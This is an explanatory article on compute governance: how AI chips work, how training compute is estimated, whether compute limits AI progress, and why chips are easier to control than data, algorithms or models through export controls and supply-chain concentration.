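# Restricting access to high-performance GPUs for AI safety

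## What are high-performance GPUs, and what would it mean to restrict them?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. AI developers later found that the same chips suited neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI, and companies now install the most powerful GPUs in data centres by the tens of thousands. Restricting access to these chips means making rules about who may buy them, rent them, connect them in large numbers or use them for certain work. This is a form of compute governance, which means governing AI by controlling computing power ("compute"). The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 for national security reasons. Some researchers make a separate case based on safety, arguing that very capable AI could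 cause harm on a huge scale and that controlling the chips is the most practical way to oversee, or if necessary stop, the projects that could build it.

### From graphics chips to AI chips

A neural network is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. To run the network, a computer repeatedly multiplies tables of weights by tables of input data. Nearly all of these multiplications have the same form, and most don't depend on each other's results. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) explains why this suits a graphics processing unit (GPU). A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a few powerful cores that do a handful of tasks very fast. A GPU has many weaker cores, so it can compute many parts of an image at once. It can split the multiplication of large tables across those cores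 just as well. Chip designers built GPUs to improve graphics, and machine learning researchers later adopted them.

Manufacturers have since adapted the chips for AI. *AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists faster memory access and low-precision arithmetic among the changes. AI tolerates less precise numbers, and calculating with them takes fewer transistors. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern AI GPU as a set of cores for multiplying matrices, connected to fast memory. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, describes Google's TPU in almost the same way, though the TPU was never a graphics chip. In NVIDIA's H100, the best-known AI GPU, only two of the 66 processing clusters can handle graphics (NVIDIA, 2022).

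The name "GPU restrictions" is slightly misleading, because a rule that covered only GPUs in the strict sense would miss the TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, counts both as AI chips alongside NVIDIA's products. Here, "AI chip" means any data-centre processor that a manufacturer has built or adapted for AI, and "GPU" is shorthand for the largest family of them.

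These chips are valuable for their memory speed as well as their arithmetic speed. The H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and NVIDIA gives its memory speed as 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Unless a program reuses each number hundreds of times, the cores sit idle while they wait for data. This is why manufacturers package expensive high-bandwidth memory with the processor.

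Links between chips matter for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so many chips share the work and constantly exchange intermediate results. NVIDIA's NVLink connection moves 900 gigabytes a second in and out of each H100, seven times the rate of the ordinary connector in a PC. The company's current flagship system has 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack, which behave as a single accelerator according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

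A gaming card lacks most of this. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* describes a card that fits in a desktop PC, has monitor ports and draws 575 watts, not far below the H100's 700. The figure for its memory speed comes from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 Technical Deep Dive*. The Rubin figures below are NVIDIA's published figures for the chip, which is now in full production.

| | RTX 5090 (gaming) | H100 (data centre) | Rubin (data centre) |
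|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink to other chips | none | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Chips needed to hold a trillion 16-bit weights | 63 | 25 | 7 |

The last row is simple division, given that a trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2,000 gigabytes. Sixty-three gaming cards could hold such a model, but they would have to pass every intermediate result through slow connectors. A good gaming card can run a small model on its own, and NVIDIA advertises it for that purpose, but it is poorly suited to a cluster, meaning many chips networked to work on one task. The difference is one of degree, however, and consumer cards keep improving.

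### Counting compute

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds the network enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts its weights to improve its outputs. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, for example each time a chatbot answers a question. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that adds a skill or changes a model's style. It takes an amount of computation between the two, according to a primer from AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme.

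One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular service gives billions of answers, so most AI compute goes to producing them, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. It also estimates that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips. A limit on large clusters would therefore hamper training and mass-market services, but would barely affect a group that had obtained a trained model and ran one copy for its own use.

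Two units with confusingly similar names measure all this. FLOP is a total, the number of arithmetic operations in a whole computation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations in each second. A chip has a speed in FLOP/s, and a training run has a size in FLOP. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the formula that connects the two:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds**

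Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they lose time to memory bottlenecks and network delays, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30–50% for large distributed runs. NVIDIA's product page lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits zeros among the weights. The peak for ordinary dense arithmetic is half that, or about 10^15 operations a second.

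Suppose a developer has 10,000 such chips and runs them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. The run in the example would have produced a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) in 2023, but would not now.

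Sevilla and colleagues also calculate this quantity from the model instead of the hardware: 2 × connections in the network × 3 × training examples × passes through the data. (The 3 accounts for the extra work of adjusting the weights after each output.) Training a language model with 400 billion connections on one pass through 14.4 trillion fragments of text also takes 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows only what chips a company used and how long it ran them can therefore estimate how big a model it could have trained, which is a large part of why compute appeals to regulators.

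If the developer had only 1,000 of the same chips, the run would still be possible, but it would take 1,000 days, or two years and nine months. A chip restriction works mainly by making a feasible project very slow. In the same time, a competitor with 10,000 chips could complete ten such runs, one after another.

Training time also depends on each chip's peak speed and on utilisation. A Rubin GPU has a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, four times that of an H100, so 1,000 Rubins would need only 250 days at the same utilisation. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. The conversion depends on the type of arithmetic, since a Rubin is almost nine times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. If slow links between chips halve utilisation to 20%, the 10,000 H100s need 200 days. A rule based only on the number of chips would not account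 for peak speed or slow links, and adding up the chips' peak speeds would still leave out the links.

### Where a rule can apply

Governments can intervene at several points between the chip factory and the finished model. The earliest option is to restrict the equipment used to make advanced chips. A country without these machines cannot easily build its own supply, but the effect takes years to appear, and chips already in its data centres keep working. Governments can also restrict sales of the chips themselves, usually through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods to certain places or users. The licence application identifies the buyer, but not necessarily the building where the chips end up. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, which would track them after the sale.

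Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a developer who cannot buy chips may be able to rent the same ones over the internet. The proposed remedy is a know-your-customer check, borrowed from banking, which would require providers to establish who their customers are. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that providers already know how many chips a customer uses, which type and when, as well as how much internet traffic goes in and out. Running a model for the public needs constant traffic, whereas a training run mostly reads data stored beside the chips. A provider could therefore often guess that a customer was training a large model without looking at the customer's data.

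Rules can also apply to large clusters, whoever owns them. An owner might have to register the site, declare its total computing power or obtain a licence before a very large training run. Large clusters are hard to overlook because they use so much power. The 10,000 H100s in the example would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, based on the power figures that Sastry and colleagues use.

Finally, restrictions could be built into the chip itself. A manufacturer could limit how many other chips each one can connect to at high speed, so that a buyer could run ordinary workloads but not assemble a huge cluster. More speculatively, a chip could require cryptographic approval from several parties before a large run began. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that chips with the networking limit did not exist, though manufacturers could perhaps develop them. Controls on equipment and chip sales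 rest on long legal practice, while on-chip limits are still largely a research programme, so the options are not equally available.

### Origins and purposes of compute governance

Hwang was among the first to treat hardware as a way to control AI. In March 2018 he called it "one tangible point of control", since chip production is more centralised and easier to monitor than software or data. He suggested export controls as one method, but warned that they might become less effective if new learning methods reduced the need for compute. In October 2022 the US government introduced such controls for a different purpose, to slow China's technological and especially military progress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment for making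 them. Sastry and colleagues, who credit Hwang, did not publish their much fuller account of how compute could help govern AI until February 2024. Most of the evidence on how chip controls work in practice comes from a policy that was not designed for AI safety.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three functions of compute governance. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. Reports from cloud providers would add to it. Allocation is influence over who gets compute and for what, whether by subsidising it for universities or denying it to a rival. Heim and colleagues also raise the possibility of a government reserve of compute that officials could use to adjust the pace of AI progress. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule, for instance by cutting off a reckless developer's access to compute. Sastry and colleagues admit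 that the functions overlap, because taking compute away from a rule-breaker is both allocation and enforcement. The paper's nineteen authors did not all endorse every mechanism in it. Several worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how governments regulate its field, and Heim and colleagues call suspicion about this healthy.

Restricting access is only one use of compute governance, and people often confuse it with the milder policy of making developers report what they do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, but it prohibited neither. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) The October 2022 export rule was a restriction, because it denied the chips to certain buyers outright. A know-your-customer check is a form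 of reporting if the provider only records names, but it restricts access if the law requires the provider to turn some customers away. Reporting also makes later restriction easier, which is one reason some people support it and others distrust it.

Few advocates want to supervise ordinary computers. AI Safety Fundamentals argues that AI chips are specialised enough for governments to regulate them without regulating the great majority of chips, and Heim and colleagues advise explicit exemptions for small-scale AI work and computing unrelated to AI. But these exemptions could also cover dangerous specialised models. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes better than human experts, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in 29 days, so an equally small and specialised dangerous model could be trained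 on a cluster far too small for most of these rules to cover.

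## Is computing power what limits advanced AI?

A chip restriction can hold back AI only where developers need more chips than they can get. People who call compute "the bottleneck" may mean any of three things. The first is that nobody can train the most capable model of the day without a vast amount of compute. The second is that a developer with few chips can never build a model that does some particular dangerous thing. The third is that compute limits the pace of research, because developers find better methods by running experiments on chips. There is good evidence for the first claim, but that evidence doesn't establish the other two, and economists still disagree about the third.

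### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors fell smoothly as the models, the training data and the compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the result in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

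**L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of weights, and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, as in the earlier calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should increase N and D in roughly equal proportion, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of it for a larger model.

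Both papers are now dated, and developers publish little about how their newer training methods scale. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, still uses the 2022 formula as its basic model. The table applies the formula to the earlier example of 10,000 H100s running for 100 days, and to developers with a tenth or ten times as many chips.

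| H100s | Compute (FLOP) | Weights | Text fragments | Loss | Loss above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 126 billion | 4.6 trillion | 1.876 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 400 billion | 14.4 trillion | 1.821 | 0.131 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.26 trillion | 45.5 trillion | 1.783 | 0.093 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29% of a model's avoidable error. These gains are reliable but expensive, so only a few very rich companies build the most advanced models.

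The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, comes closer than loss to measuring what models can do. No one can tell from a loss of 1.783, for example, whether a model can write a working cyberattack. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. That is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its much later Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate may overstate the effect of compute, because the developers with the most chips also tend to have good data and new methods.

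Compute is necessary for building a frontier model, but it isn't sufficient. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Scaling laws describe what happens when a developer adds compute without changing its training methods, so a developer with worse methods can use more compute than its competitors and still not pull ahead.

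### How fast compute grows, and where it goes

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Over that period, developers have used more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Few developers have disclosed their training compute since 2024, so the recent part of the trend relies heavily on estimates.

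The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about 5 times a year, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which explains part of the difference. On these averages, the computing power in use at any one time during a frontier run must still have grown about 3.6 times a year (5 ÷ 1.4), so the largest runs have been taking a rising share of the world's chips.

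Training runs cannot keep getting longer, and the leading laboratories' computing power cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply. According to Epoch AI, runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and frontier developers will reach that length around 2027. The laboratories can still outgrow supply for a while because other organisations use much of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that this may end within a few years, after which the laboratories' computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production. Companies already spend almost $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, so they could not easily speed up production. The slowdown would be a fair test of whether computing power limits advanced AI. If it does, capabilities should also improve more slowly, unless better methods make up the difference.

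The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai, which spent $216 million, and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer, which spent $141 million. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese totals from stock market filings, but they had to estimate the cost of most final runs, with wide margins of error. The final runs' share of computation is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less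 efficiently.

Developers also spend compute on inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60% and 40%. Amazon's share for inference is much higher because its cloud business serves a far wider range of customers. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's proportions are typical, a frontier developer spends only about 6% of its compute budget on final training runs. Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because AI systems now do much of the programming. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues.

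### What developers short of chips report

On 16 November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and several of those companies described the effects within days. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). His colleague James Mitchell expected no effect on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs inference and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rules would affect next year's products and services, but that the company's own T-Head chips could already train very large models. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from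 over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that both companies also warned they might cut their expansion plans.

DeepSeek seems to have had trouble with inference. According to Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, users reported in November that the company was cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who didn't pay. A chip shortage can therefore restrict the use of existing models as well as delay new ones.

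Executives have reasons to blame regulators for delays and to reassure shareholders about other matters. Lau's statement is fairly credible, because companies don't like telling investors that their main model will be late. Wu's confidence in T-Head deserves more caution, because Alibaba plans to take that business public.

American developers also appear to want far more chips than they have. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it, according to Epoch AI. Some of this demand comes from customers who want to use existing models, so not all of it is evidence that computing power limits the development of more advanced ones.

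### What the frontier evidence leaves open

Suppose a government cuts a developer from 100,000 H100s to 10,000. In the table above, its best model's loss rises from 1.783 to 1.821, and the developer drops behind the frontier. But as methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. If it falls threefold a year, one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the developer makes up for the tenfold loss of chips in about two years. Compute therefore limits which capabilities a developer can reach this year with known methods, but the amount needed for any given capability isn't fixed. Some specialised systems, such as AlphaFold 2, never needed frontier amounts of compute.

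Developers with few chips could still lead in developing new methods if an idea that improves a final training run on 100,000 chips can come from an experiment on 100. Some have made real contributions. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, which reduces the compute needed to train models by trial and error. It adds that a shortage of compute can lead a laboratory to take risks on efficient methods. But laboratories with more chips can check whether a promising method still works in a large model.

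OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that computing power limits advanced AI, but doesn't prove it. The budget shows that OpenAI's managers think experiments are worth the price, but not how much more slowly the company would learn with half as many, or whether better researchers could make up the loss by choosing their experiments more carefully.

### Can researchers substitute for compute?

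Economists have a standard tool for this kind of question, the constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

**F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

F is the effective research effort, K is the compute available for research and L is the intellectual labour supplied by people or AI systems. The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a developer can replace one input with the other. If σ is above 1, more labour can raise research effort without limit even when compute stays fixed, but if σ is below 1, fixed compute limits how far labour can raise it.

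If γ is ½ and K, L and F all start at 1, the formula becomes F = (½√K + ½√L)² when σ = 2, and K and L are easy to substitute for each other. When σ = ½, it becomes F = 1 / (½/K + ½/L), and substitution is hard.

| Change | F when σ = 2 | F when σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour, same compute | 30 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited labour, same compute | no limit | 2 |
| Same labour, a tenth of the compute | 0.43 | 0.18 |
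| Labour needed to make up for that loss | 2.8 times | no amount is enough |

The last two rows describe a chip restriction. A developer that loses 90% of its research compute can recover by hiring if σ is 2, but not if σ is ½.

The first two rows matter because AI systems may soon do most AI research. They could then enormously increase the supply of research labour without new chips, find better methods, and use those methods to create still more labour. Researchers call this hypothetical loop a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next so much easier to find that human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, the requirement is much weaker, and past research might meet it.

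A high σ weakens chip restrictions less than it first appears to, however, because AI researchers also need chips to run on. A laboratory that relied almost wholly on AI researchers and lost 90% of its chips would lose 90% of both its experiments and its workforce. The formula has constant returns to scale, so the laboratory's research effort would also fall by 90%, whatever the value of σ. It could recover only as better software let it run more AI researchers on each chip.

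To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and they measured how far the companies shifted from staff towards compute in response. The simple model gave a σ of 2.58, which means compute can easily replace staff, and vice versa. In a second version, the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which cost more as models grow. This version gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra large experiments.

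Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant for ten years. Their second model depends on that number, and they acknowledge that the result "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The simple model is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different calculation lowered its σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the critical value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

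One estimate for US manufacturing puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, at 0.7. If labour and compute had equal weights, the same value would cap AI research at about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing data cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas AI could increase research labour many thousandfold. Better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. Forethought prefers a σ of about 0.83 to 1, at which compute would hardly slow research until labour had grown around 100,000-fold. It gives a 10–40% chance that software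 progress alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year.

Forethought disputes that large experiments are the true bottleneck. It points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so developers can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest runs, yet algorithms have kept improving. But according to Epoch AI, much of the measured improvement may come from a few inventions that help more at larger scales. If so, efficiency appeared to keep rising because training runs kept getting larger, and it could stall if they stopped growing. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, likewise thinks the dispute depends on whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones.

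Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on compute as mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They report estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, assuming nothing else limits progress. Anything above 1 means that fully automated research would accelerate. In the intermediate case of σ = 1, only labour's share of the returns counts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that split applied here, the returns would fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and progress would gradually slow.

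Cunningham and colleagues also calculate more directly that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, but expect the figure to rise as models improve. No laboratory has published what it spends on running AI researchers, one of the main numbers the calculation needs. A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models AI replacing human researchers but deliberately excludes shortages of compute for experiments.

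### Data, talent, power and distillation

Data is the strongest alternative to compute as the main limit. Suppose the developer with 100,000 H100s could find only 14.4 trillion fragments of suitable text, not 45.5 trillion, and put all its extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.796 instead of 1.783, so the developer would lose a third of the benefit of the extra compute. With that much text, no amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.775. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028.

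Developers can partly replace the missing data with compute. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts at a problem, check them automatically and learn from the successful ones. This is harder in biology, where checking may require slow and costly laboratory work. Compute could therefore remain the main limit on AI that writes software, while experimental data limits AI that designs organisms. Chip restrictions would then be less effective against biological dangers than digital ones.

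Talent is harder to measure. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of average. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they are consistent with Grok 4, which had plenty of compute and no clear lead.

Electric power limits how many AI chips can run. The largest AI data centres need almost a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Local opposition adds delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Where power is a tighter limit than chip supply, a modest cut in chip sales would change little, because there would have been no power for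 the chips that went unsold.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer avoid much of the compute-intensive search for methods that work. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show a pattern. Distillation undermines the claim that compute limits any given capability, but it works only after someone else has trained the stronger model, and whoever trains the strongest model still needs the chips.

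## Why are chips easier to control than data, algorithms or models?

A government that wanted to slow an AI developer could in principle restrict its data, its methods or its staff instead of its chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best target because it has four useful properties. Large amounts of it are easy to detect, its owner can exclude other people from it, anyone can measure it, and it comes from a very concentrated supply chain. They rated the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on each property:

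| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and newer evidence supports some of the "high" ratings for compute better than others.

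### Finding chips

Because large computing sites are detectable, a government can find ones that their owners have not declared, including sites in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how outside researchers read local permits and search satellite images for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. From the number and size of the fans, they estimate how much heat a building gives off, and so how much power its computers draw. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they misidentified the cooling equipment and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.

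On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A government with its own satellites and the power to demand records should do better than a small research group. But Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre can hold tens of thousands of advanced chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, so *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) goes too far in claiming that nobody can acquire or use that many inconspicuously. Satellite images also can't show who is using the chips, or for what.

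Data, algorithms and models are far harder to find than chips. A portable drive can hold the weights of the largest open-weight models, which take up about a terabyte according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

### Withholding and counting them

Compute is excludable, so a government can deny it to a particular developer. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one customer is using it, nobody else can use the same capacity. Hackers can steal time on a chip, but the operator can cut them off. By contrast, every reader of a published algorithm can keep a copy. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. A company can keep a model's weights private, but it cannot recall them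 after a theft or a release. Barnett adds that even a developer who had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might be unable to prove it to other countries.

Whoever has a chip controls who can use it. A government can order a cloud company under its own laws to cut off a customer, but it cannot do the same for a chip that is already in an uncooperative country.

A regulator can set a limit on chips and check whether someone has exceeded it, because officials can count chips and look up their speeds. They have no good way to measure talent. Scientists' citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers. Outsiders' estimates of chip numbers are still rough. Most of those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, mainly because companies do not consistently disclose their sales. A regulator could fix this by requiring disclosure.

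Choosing a unit of computing power is harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), which covers about 500 large AI clusters, reports that American clusters had about five times the computing power of Chinese ones in operations per second, but nearly eight times as much in H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, so a chip without 8-bit arithmetic counts for only half as much as an H100 with the same 16-bit speed. A treaty limit in H100-equivalents would therefore allow some countries more 16-bit computing power than others. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), largely avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it uses.

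### From lithography machine to data centre

The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated, so a government can influence the whole market through a few companies. The most advanced chips depend on machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently.

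Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. NVIDIA's chips made up 65.5% of the AI computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Google's made up about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's 3%.

NVIDIA owns no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC of Taiwan, the largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Across all kinds of chips, TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC, a Chinese company, 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share of the foundry market for advanced chips has been higher, at about 90% in 2020, but it now has more competition. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both released chips made with the newest generation of manufacturing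 technology, called 2-nanometre, before TSMC did. Samsung has also won orders for an AI chip from NVIDIA, according to Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the research firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein could estimate each company's sales from South Korea's regional export statistics because their plants are in different provinces. When an industry has so few factories, outsiders can track a good deal of its output from public records.

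A packaging plant then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work too. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the packages into servers and ship them to data centres. Assembly is more competitive than the earlier steps, and it can obscure where chips go. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be an assembler rather than the company that will use the chips.

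A government can restrict chips without influence over every step of their production. Because ASML has a monopoly, the Netherlands, or a country with influence over it, can limit who builds advanced factories. Controlling memory would require both South Korea and the United States, where Micron is based, to cooperate. The controls would affect few other chipmakers, since Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

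### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a government would reach them mainly through these companies.

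Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell to about 15%. The United States hosted about 75% of the total and China 15%. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. The two figures for China aren't directly comparable, because Pilz and colleagues counted clusters by location and captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity, while Epoch AI counted chips by owner and left out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to legal ownership, but neither shows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

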